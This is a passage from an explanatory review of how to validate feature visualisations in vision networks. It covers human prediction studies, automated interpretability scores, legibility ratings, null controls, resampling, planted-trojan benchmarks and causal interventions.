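Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline (more than 26 points against 23).

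Resemblance offers another way to succeed without understanding. An automated substitute for human viewers shows how far it can go. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, wrote a program that does the same task by comparing images. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references E, as judged by the similarity measure DreamSim. For strong references E₊ and weak references E₋, define

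D(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋).

If q₊ is the strongly activating photograph and q₋ the weakly activating one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[D(q₊) − D(q₋)])).

The constant α sets how strongly p depends on the difference between D(q₊) and D(q₋). With invented values of D(q₊) = 0.30, D(q₋) = −0.05 and α = 6, p is 0.89. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

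For the units from the 2023 study, this score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Chance variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The team then used the program to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and tested those units on 236 new people. People were most accurate on the units predicted to be easiest and least accurate on those predicted to be hardest.

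This is excellent evidence that the program can stand in for people on this task. It also raises doubts about the task, because the program only measures which images look alike, so a high score doesn't require any idea of what a unit responds to. Ross and colleagues similarly found that viewers could answer questions about latent dimensions by matching pictures by eye. People may still use a richer method than the program does and merely find the same units easy.

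An earlier substitute, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), used another similarity measure, LPIPS, and matched human judgments mainly in the early layers of ResNet-50. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead measures properties of the example images themselves, such as how clear their common theme is and whether they show several distinct themes, and compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

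Automated scoring let Zimmermann and colleagues survey more than 70 million units in 835 models. They found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. Their main results use photographs as references, so those results don't establish how useful generated pictures are.

### Natural examples can mislead too

Photographs show other things besides the feature, and this is not the only objection to using them as the baseline. A researcher who collects only the photographs that activate a feature most sees nothing of the rest of its activation range. The comparison may also unfairly favor photographs, because the images people have to judge are themselves photographs with extreme activations.

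Borowski and colleagues answer the charge of unfairness by saying that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address other content that appears alongside the feature in photographs. If the top photographs for a grass unit all show cows, a participant who takes it for a cow unit will choose correctly whenever the new photograph also shows a cow in a meadow. The 92% accuracy with photographs may therefore include many correct answers given for the wrong reason.

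The covering task reduces this problem because the two copies differ only in what the square hides. Photographs lost their advantage in this task, which suggests that some of it came from accompanying content. But generated pictures had no clear lead either, and combining both types worked no better than using either alone. These results therefore don't support the claim that generated pictures solve the problem.

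The objection about the top of the activation range applies to both kinds of image. Photographs helped viewers much less in the harder version of the 2023 task, though generated pictures started lower and ended near chance. A researcher can sample photographs from every level of activation, including moderate ones, instead of showing only the top nine, but the experiments did not do this. A researcher can similarly generate pictures for a chosen level, as in the tennis example.

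*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that finding each image by searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, while generating one with its diffusion method, EnergyDPS, took 96 seconds. The difference would shrink for a researcher studying thousands of features, who could record every feature's activations in a single pass through the photographs.

Generated pictures may still help with particular features, such as the diagonal layout in Stable Diffusion. But the prediction experiments give no reason to generally prefer them to photographs.

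### Rating how clear the pictures are

The prediction experiments all used pictures made without a trained generator, so the results could differ for a modern diffusion model. The best recent evidence on diffusion pictures is about legibility. Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and the prompt-based DiffExplainer on 100 random dictionary entries for DINOv3, and set the methods to produce similar activations.

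Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated the pictures. For each feature and method, they saw four pictures in a grid, without the method's name. They wrote a short description of what the four had in common and scored its clarity from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear, with strong support from the images).

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
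| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Published human average | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Average of all four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variation between descriptions | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |
| QualiCLIP (image quality) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
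| NRQM (image quality) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |

The published human averages match the ratings of only the first three people. Including the fourth changes the averages slightly and puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS keeps a clear lead, and all six raters put it first.

The raters disagreed widely about the size of the lead. EnergyDPS was only 0.13 ahead of MACO for the first rater but 2.55 ahead for the third, who gave MACO the lowest score almost every time. With four raters, one strict or generous person can change the average considerably. The scoring rules reward "visually informative images" as well as a clear concept, so part of the score may reflect how sharp and natural the pictures look.

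The team measured agreement by converting the descriptions into lists of numbers with CLIP and calculating how much they varied, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. Descriptions of EnergyDPS pictures varied least, about 14% less than for MACO but only 5% less than for DiffExplainer, and the team gives no margin of error. Low variation could also mean that raters used the same broad words for many features.

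The ratings provide some evidence that the feature affects what viewers see. Four unguided pictures from an ImageNet generator would usually show unrelated things, so raters would rarely find a clear shared concept. The team also used EnergyDPS on 100 individual neurons, with GPT-5.4 as the only rater. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the dictionary entries 2.90, and 28% of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of entries. Both sets of pictures came from the same generator, so the generator can't by itself explain why the pictures for dictionary entries were clearer.

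This study shows that EnergyDPS pictures are more legible than those of two rival methods. No one had to predict an activation, and the raters did not score sets of natural photographs. It is not yet known whether EnergyDPS pictures would beat the photographs in Borowski's task.

### Pictures that borrow from photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made pictures easier to read without a trained generator. They start from a random image and adjust it until the activations in several layers of the network have the same spread of values as those caused by 50 real images. The real images are random photographs with the chosen label, such as "espresso", or, for a unit inside the network, small patches of photographs that strongly activate that unit.

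In the first study, 58 volunteers scored how well pictures matched a given word, then how well pictures for inner units matched photographs that activate those units. They also described some pictures in their own words. VITAL did better than the other methods in nearly all cases.

The method's success in the second task is partly due to its design, because it imitates strongly activating image patches and the volunteers judged whether the results resembled strongly activating photographs. Someone could get an excellent score by copying those photographs, without learning anything about the unit.

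A second study tested prediction with 42 participants, using the protocol of the 2021 covering experiment. The table gives the share of correct answers, with average confidence out of 3 in brackets.

| Method | Label units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% (2.81) | 95.2% (2.43) |
| DeepInversion | 100% (2.62) | not tested |
| MACO | 92.9% (2.51) | 88.9% (2.14) |
| Older Fourier method | 90.5% (2.45) | 87.3% (2.05) |

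These results are encouraging, but the study used only four label units and nine inner units. If each participant gave one answer per method for the label units, VITAL's lead over MACO on those units amounts to three answers. All the scores are far above the 68% in the 2021 experiment, so the questions were probably easier. The study had no comparison group that answered without pictures, so we can't calculate how much the pictures helped.

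### Why a clearer picture can be less faithful

VITAL's pictures of the label "agaric", a kind of mushroom, illustrate the conflict between legibility and faithfulness. The picture shows a whole mushroom, including the stem, unless the method weights activations by relevance, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the network's decision. The weighted picture shows little more than the cap and the colour of the spore print, apparently because the network relies on them.

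*VITAL* describes this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and its standard pictures for labels leave out the weighting. A volunteer rating how well pictures match the word "mushroom" will probably prefer one with a stem. But someone who uses that picture to predict the network's response may wrongly expect the response to change when the stem is hidden.

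A generator's additions can also mislead viewers, like the dog's face in the picture of the fur unit. The altered networks that Geirhos and colleagues built are the extreme case. One of their units responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image produces a picture of a doughnut. Viewers can recognize the doughnut, but they will predict the unit's responses wrongly if they rely on it.

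#### Scores for quality and recognition

Image-quality scores can't detect such errors because they are computed from the picture alone, without reference to the feature. They also don't track legibility well. DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS had practically equal NRQM scores, but raters put them about a point apart on clarity. MACO scored well above DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP, but the published average human ratings for the two were almost identical.

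Another common test is whether a classifier gives a generated picture the intended label. Görgün and colleagues checked how this score responds to bad source material by mixing photographs of other things into the references for each label. With 20 such photographs, ResNet-50, the network being visualised, still gave the intended label to 99.9% of the pictures. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, recognised the label in only 47% of them, down from 67%. The ResNet-50 score therefore barely changed despite a large change in the pictures' content.

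Scoring by CLIP is more independent, but it measures how typical a picture is of a word. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68% of VITAL's pictures and 65% of real photographs. A generated picture can be more typical of a word than a photograph is without showing more accurately what the network responds to. Recognition scores also make little sense for most features inside a network, because those features have no known label.

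Such scores also depend heavily on settings. In Görgün's tests, ResNet-50 gave MACO's pictures the intended label 29% of the time, far below the rates MACO's developers had reported for other classifiers.

#### Errors that raters share

An ImageNet generator has learned which objects and backgrounds usually appear together. Human raters have learned much the same from everyday life, and AI raters and CLIP have learned it from huge collections of images and text. All of them are therefore likely to make the same mistake about the fur unit.

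Adding raters reduces the effect of individual quirks but doesn't correct errors they all make. The agreement between people and AI models in Zhou's study is therefore weaker confirmation than six independent judgements would be. Shared errors may be most likely for features without a familiar name. Raters shown four scenes with the same diagonal layout, for example, may look for a common object, find none and call the pictures unclear.

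When Colin and colleagues tested six models with 377 people, the models whose features people located more accurately also got more similar descriptions, with a correlation of 0.82. Six models is a small sample, though, and because participants also saw photographs and heatmaps, the result doesn't show what the generated pictures contributed.

Participants' confidence was a poorer guide. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but they scored lowest at locating those features (71, where chance is 50), and their descriptions of them agreed least. For a supervised vision transformer of the same size, they were slightly less confident, at 3.61, but scored 86 at locating features.

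## Evidence that would tie a picture to a feature

To tie a picture to a feature, the researcher has to change something such as the signal behind the picture, the generator, the test images or the network itself, and check whether the outcome changes as it should if the label is right. Asking more viewers isn't enough, because they can all make the same mistake.

Seven kinds of test tie a picture to a feature. The imagined unit 40, labelled "roof tiles" because its picture shows overlapping plates, can illustrate most of them.

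### Replacing the feature with an unrelated signal

In a null control, the researcher repeats the search with the same generator, settings and random seeds, but maximises something other than unit 40. If the plates appear again, unit 40 probably isn't the reason for them.

The replacement can be another feature, a random direction in the same layer, or the same unit in a copy of the network with random weights. Another feature is the best choice for showing what the generator tends to draw regardless of the feature, because the search still runs on a trained network and should still produce objects. A random direction helps to check whether the feature is worth studying. Random directions often give interpretable pictures too, so a clear picture isn't evidence that the network uses a particular direction. A misleading picture is most likely to pass the test when the replacement is a unit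 with random weights. An untrained unit probably doesn't respond to objects, so its picture may lack plates only because nothing pushes the generator towards any object.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, dictionary entry 9984 produced diagonal strokes. While tuning the method, the researchers also got diagonal strokes, in green, for entry 15. Entry 15 may respond to diagonals too, or the method may tend to draw strokes. A null control, using pictures of many unrelated entries, would help to decide between these explanations.

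#### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Viewers see the picture of unit 40 and choose the more activating of two photographs 80% of the time. Other viewers judge the same photographs after seeing pictures of unrelated features, and they score 72%. Guessing would give 50%. The dependence score, which is the drop under the null control, is

Λ = 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08,

and as a share of the above-chance score it is

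Λ̃ = 0.08 / (0.80 − 0.50) ≈ 0.27.

Viewers scored 80% with the picture of unit 40, but they scored nearly as high with the wrong picture. Perhaps the photographs that activate unit 40 are full of detail and the others are mostly sky, so any detailed picture would help viewers choose correctly. The picture of unit 40 may still be accurate, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is. A fairer version would pair photographs with similar amounts of detail.

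For a second imagined unit, number 41, viewers also score 80%, but with pictures of unrelated features they score only 52%. Λ is 0.28 and Λ̃ is 0.93, so nearly all of their success depends on having the right picture.

That doesn't show that the label is correct. Suppose the picture of unit 41 shows a fox's face and the unrelated pictures show vegetables and buildings. Viewers may have learned only that the unit responds to animals. If pictures of other animal features were used as a control and gave 76%, Λ̃ would fall to 13%, and the label "fox" would have little support. This control corresponds to the within-category null in brain decoding.

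Λ̃ can also make a weak picture look strong. If viewers score 52% with the right picture and 50% with the wrong one, Λ̃ is 100%, although the picture barely helps. Researchers should therefore report the original scores as well.

Small experiments also give noisy scores. With 100 independent answers in each condition, the standard error of Λ for unit 40 is about 0.06, so a value of 0.08 could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.02. For brain decoding, Zhang and colleagues propose a permutation test with at least 1,000 shuffles where feasible. A researcher could adapt this to network features by randomly reassigning pictures to features and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Zhang and colleagues also ask researchers to fix the number of samples and the rule for selecting them in advance, so that they can't keep only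 the pictures that happen to work.

### Changing the generator

If a diffusion model, a GAN and a search without a trained generator all produce pictures of overlapping plates for unit 40, but only one adds a sloping surface, the researcher keeps only the plates in the explanation of the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compared priors and concluded that an explanation holds only relative to the prior that produced it.

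Keeping only the content that two generators both draw can remove content that one of them tends to add regardless of the feature. This works better when the generators' errors are more independent. Suppose one generator draws tiles for 30% of the features that have nothing to do with tiles. If a second generator makes the same error independently and equally often, both will draw tiles for only 9% of these features. If it repeats nine out of ten of the first generator's errors, both will draw tiles for 27% of them, and the second generator will have helped very little.

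Generators trained on similar photographs are likely to share errors, and generators can also be related by design. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes XDream, which searches a generator's input codes using only measured responses, so it is suitable for real neurons. Its generators belong to the family that Nguyen and colleagues used, which is built on the features of a convolutional classifier. The paper notes that their internal representation is therefore similar to that of convolutional networks, and it suggests trying unrelated generators such as BigGAN. Agreement between two generators in this family would be weak evidence that a picture's content comes from the feature.

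Content that disappears when the generator changes may still be real. A generator trained only on faces can't draw roof tiles, so the plates in unit 40's picture would disappear with that generator. Some misleading content will also remain through every change. The dog in the fur unit's picture, for example, would probably appear with any generator trained on photographs.

### Holding a representation fixed and resampling

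When a researcher turns a layer's activations back into an image, the generator fills in whatever the activations don't specify. To tell which details the generator added, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, generated many images from the same representation. Details that all the images share are probably in the representation, and the generator probably added the ones that vary.

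In one study, researchers trained a separate diffusion model for each kind of representation, giving it the numbers a network computes for an image. Several of the networks had learned without labels. These have a main part, the backbone, and a small part on top, the projector, which engineers usually discard after training. Images generated from the backbone's output kept much of the original scene, while those generated from the projector's output kept the overall content but not its context. In a separate measurement, linear classifiers were about ten percentage points less accurate on the projector's output, which supports the reading that it holds less information about the image.

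Variation could also mean that the diffusion model ignored part of the representation. To check, Bordes and his co-authors passed the generated images back through the network and ranked 50,000 real photographs by how closely their representations matched those of the generated images. For two networks, the original photograph came first almost every time, with average ranks of 1.00 and 1.01. This is reassuring, but the check is coarse because a generated image only has to be closer to its original than to the other photographs. It could miss a difference in pose that the representation does contain.

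*From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (Balmaseda, Lin and Yang, October 2026) gives a recent example. It describes SCION, a single network that learns to represent images and to generate them from its own representations, without labels or pretrained parts. Given the representation of a real photograph, SCION generated an image with the same kind of subject and scene, but the pose, colours, markings and background could differ. From a photograph of a cup, it generated a cup with a different decoration. Someone who saw only the generated cup could not tell that the network had filled in the decoration.

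Balmaseda and colleagues present these examples as illustrations, not as a measurement of accuracy or diversity. Each one pairs a photograph with a single generated image. A changed decoration suggests that the representation doesn't fix the decoration, but a single image can't show whether a preserved cup would appear again in another sample. The team also used guidance to strengthen the representation's influence, which typically reduces variety and may make some content look more stable than it is. The photographs came from SCION's training data, and the team did not test whether SCION had memorised any of them.

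Even with many samples, content that appears in all of them can come from the generator. If the generator draws grass behind 70% of dogs, five samples will all show grass 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and twenty samples will all show it only 0.08% of the time. But if it draws water under every boat, every sample with a boat will show water, whether or not the representation contains it.

To use this test on a single feature, the researcher must hold the feature's activation fixed, which constrains the image far less than fixing a whole representation does. Suppose fifty samples with an activation near 38 all contain overlapping plates, on roofs in some and on fish in others. The researcher should then replace the label "roof tiles" with something like "overlapping curves".

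### Predicting responses to new photographs

A label implies a prediction about which photographs will activate the feature. To test that prediction, one person writes down what the generated picture shows. A second person, who has seen neither the picture nor any photographs ranked by activation, uses that description to predict the feature's response to new photographs.

These photographs should cover the whole activation range, because viewers of generated pictures scored close to chance when the test photographs were slightly less extreme. They should also include near-misses. For unit 40, these could be fish scales and pine cones, which have overlapping curves but no tiles, and flat metal roofs, which appear in the same surroundings as tiles but have no plates.

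The choice of score matters as well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets, meaning dogs and cats. "Dog" is too narrow a label for it and "animal" is too broad. The table below uses a larger, invented version of their example, with 10 photographs of dogs, 10 of cats, 80 of other animals and 900 without animals. The unit's activation is 1 for pets and 0 for everything else. The scores are:

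- recall, the share of activating photographs that fit the label
- AUC, the probability that a photograph that fits the label activates the unit more than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half
- mean difference, the average activation for photographs that fit the label minus the average for the rest
- intersection over union (IoU), the number of photographs that fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these
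- the ordinary correlation between label and activation

| Label | Recall | AUC | Mean difference | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". AUC and the mean difference hardly penalise "dog", because the cats it misses are only ten of the 990 photographs without dogs. IoU and correlation clearly rank "pet", the right label, above both "animal" and "dog".

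Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for evaluating descriptions of features, first by removing half of the correct labels at random and then by adding extra labels. Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two that combine recall with precision (F1 and AUPRC). Recall on the most activating images failed, although it may be the most common way to evaluate a description. Scores based on a sample of top and random images also failed. The team regards passing as a minimum requirement and recommends finding a description with one set of data and testing it with another.

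A description that predicts responses across the whole range is unlikely to be an artifact of the generator. But this test can't distinguish between things that always occur together in the photographs, such as cows and meadows. Near-misses can test only alternatives that the researcher has thought of and can find photographs of.

### Generating new images from the description

If there are no suitable photographs of cows on sand or of meadows without cows, the researcher can use a text-to-image model to generate images from the written description and then measure the feature's response to them.

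*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind, on real neurons from macaque monkeys. It covered 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a mid-level area. The test used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image.

For each neuron, a twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 most activating photographs and condensed them into a description. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, Gemini did the same with the 15 least activating photographs. The text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 then generated images from the descriptions. The team rotated, scaled and shifted each image to suit the neuron. As a null control, the team made the same adjustments to random photographs.

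| Area and description | Required response, relative to photographs | Neurons that reached it with described images | Neurons that reached it with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

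At a 99th-percentile threshold, the described images still succeeded for 84.4% of V4 neurons, and the random photographs succeeded for none. The V1 descriptions also named oriented edges and spatial frequencies, which neuroscientists already knew V1 neurons prefer. This is a useful check because nobody had given the method that information.

The twins predicted all of these responses, and no monkey saw the images. The team kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which made up 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. A neuron counted as a success if its best generated image passed the threshold, so its other images may have done worse. Lad and his co-authors point out that reaching the top 5% is easier than matching the 15 photographs behind the description. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the twins may share biases, since all three depend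 on data resembling ImageNet.

The null control partly addresses this concern, because random photographs pass through the same twins and do much worse. But generated images may be cleaner or have stronger contrast than photographs, which could activate many neurons regardless of the description. Images generated from another neuron's description would be a stricter control.

*CoSy*, a method for units in artificial networks, has the same weakness. *CoSy* (2024) generates images from a unit's description and compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to random natural images. It uses two scores. One is AUC, and the other is the mean activation difference, which *LINE* (2026) writes out when applying CoSy to a new method for describing units:

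(average for generated images − average for control images) / standard deviation for control images.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that both kinds of score fail their checks. For example, if a unit responds to all overlapping curves, images of roof tiles will activate it strongly, and the label "roof tiles" will score very well. The researcher would discover that the label is too narrow only by also generating images of other overlapping curves, such as fish scales and pine cones, and seeing that they activate the unit too.

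LINE generates images of candidate concepts while it searches for a description. If the same text-to-image model then makes the test images, a description may succeed because it suits the way that model tends to draw things. Using a different model for the final test would reduce this risk. Researchers should also check that the images match the description, because a model prompted for an empty meadow may add a cow.

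### Planting a feature with a known answer

Researchers can also build something into a network and check whether pictures help people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with trojans, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong label. They retrained a ResNet50 so that, for example, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the network classify the photograph as a cicada.

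Researchers planted twelve trojans in a network. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style, such as jaguar fur, and four by an everyday object. The researchers used each of seven existing methods and two new ones to generate 100 pictures per trojan, and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own measure. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

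No method reached 50% on average, and the best reached 49%. The four strongest methods were:

- activation maximisation of the target label's unit, with a small network drawing the image
- two methods that use an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier
- SNAFUE, which looks for real image patches that resemble such generated patches

Searches that adjust an image's wave patterns, as many feature visualisation tools do, did not convincingly succeed. Pictures of ten inner neurons linked to the target label helped less than pictures of the label's own unit. Casper and his co-authors suggest that several neurons may represent a trigger jointly, and that pictures of single neurons add irrelevant content. No method worked for the style trojans. People did best overall when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, though the margin was not statistically significant.

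*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later round, in which one entry beat the 49% record. Researchers could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Method | How it works | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | searches real image patches | 1 of 4 |
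| Prototype Generation | adjusts pixels under weak constraints | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | refines a rough picture with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | ranks words, makes no pictures | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | fine-tunes an image generator | 4 of 4 |

FEUD produced the most realistic pictures, but its team guessed "basket" when the trigger was a carrot. The two methods that found all four triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words that only the altered network was sensitive to. This comparison is a very effective null control, but a researcher studying an ordinary feature has no copy of the network that differs only in lacking that feature.

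These benchmarks assess a method and can't confirm an individual picture, and they probably overestimate how well the method works elsewhere. Training creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label, and the 2023 team chose triggers that the public would recognise. With eight options, people can also succeed by elimination. Casper and colleagues add that a recognisable picture may affect the network through hidden patterns rather than through the object that people see.

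Researchers can also test latent traversals on data with planted answers. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts, which are incidental properties that predict a label in a particular data set. They trained a VAE, ranked the numbers in its code by how well they separated the labels, and had a person inspect their traversals. This recovered known shortcuts such as the colours in Colored MNIST (handwritten digits) and the backgrounds in Waterbirds (bird photographs). In all six data sets, the shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers.

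The method also revealed that close-ups in a collection of lemon photographs tended to have the label "bad quality", a shortcut that the team believes nobody had reported before. To confirm what a traversal shows, Müller and colleagues recommend looking at the real images with the highest and lowest values of the number it varies. However, someone who already knows the shortcut may recognise it too readily. The results also concern patterns in the data, which a particular classifier may or may not use.

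### Changing the feature inside the network

The tests so far either leave the network's computation unchanged or compare finished networks. In an intervention, the researcher changes the feature's activation while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. If CaffeNet uses unit 40 to recognise roof tiles, setting the unit to zero should make the network worse at recognising tiled roofs but should not affect most other classes.

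In an image generator, the effect of intervening on a feature is visible. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied features from transcoders trained on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. To intervene, they multiplied a feature's activation by a number α. Values below 1 weaken the feature, values above 1 strengthen it and negative values reverse its effect.

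Ten of the experiments used blind labelling. Annotators answered a multiple-choice question for each pair of images made from the same seed, one with the intervention and one without, and did not know which was which. Five experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, and the other five had one.

The team also traced which earlier features contribute to a chosen one. In one experiment, it tried to overcome the model's habit of drawing an object in its usual colour. Intervening on features chosen by tracing corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. This method also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time. A failed intervention on one feature therefore doesn't prove that the feature's label is wrong, because other features may contribute to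 the same effect.

Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 of these traces. They kept a trace if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. This avoids selecting only successful interventions, but we still can't tell what share of all features would pass.

A strong enough change to almost any part of a network will alter the output, so interventions also need controls. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examines a plane in the activation space of PixArt-α, another image generator, that carries information about the direction an object is seen from. The study sets a position in this plane to its average or moves it to the opposite direction. It then makes the same edits in a random plane, along the two strongest remaining directions, and in a set of six directions that together vary as much as the original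 plane. The matched set matters because activations may hardly vary in a random plane, so editing that plane might change little whatever it represents.

Even a well-controlled intervention shows only what a feature causes, which may differ from what activates it. For example, a unit could respond to wet roads and make the network more likely to answer "umbrella". The intervention would then support the label "umbrella", but a picture made by activation maximisation should show a wet road.

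### Which claims need which tests

A label such as "roof tiles" usually implies that tiles activate the unit, but a single picture with its measured activation supports only the weakest claim in the table below. Each later claim about a picture also needs the evidence listed above it. The last row concerns the method as a whole. To claim that a network processes a generated picture as it does photographs, a researcher would also need the layer-by-layer comparison.

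| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The picture activates the feature. | Measured activation, compared with that of unguided pictures |
| The feature affected what the picture shows. | Null controls with the same generator and seeds |
| This particular content comes from the feature. | Content that survives resampling and unrelated generators, and is more common than in unguided pictures |
| The content predicts which photographs activate the feature. | Predictions for new photographs across the whole activation range, with near-misses and a score that penalises both narrow and broad labels |
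| The content itself activates the feature, not something that accompanies it. | New images that show the content without its usual surroundings, and the surroundings without the content |
| The network uses the feature for this content. | Interventions, compared with equally large changes elsewhere in the layer |
| The method works on features that nobody has checked. | Planted features that resemble the ones of interest, with failures included in the success rate |
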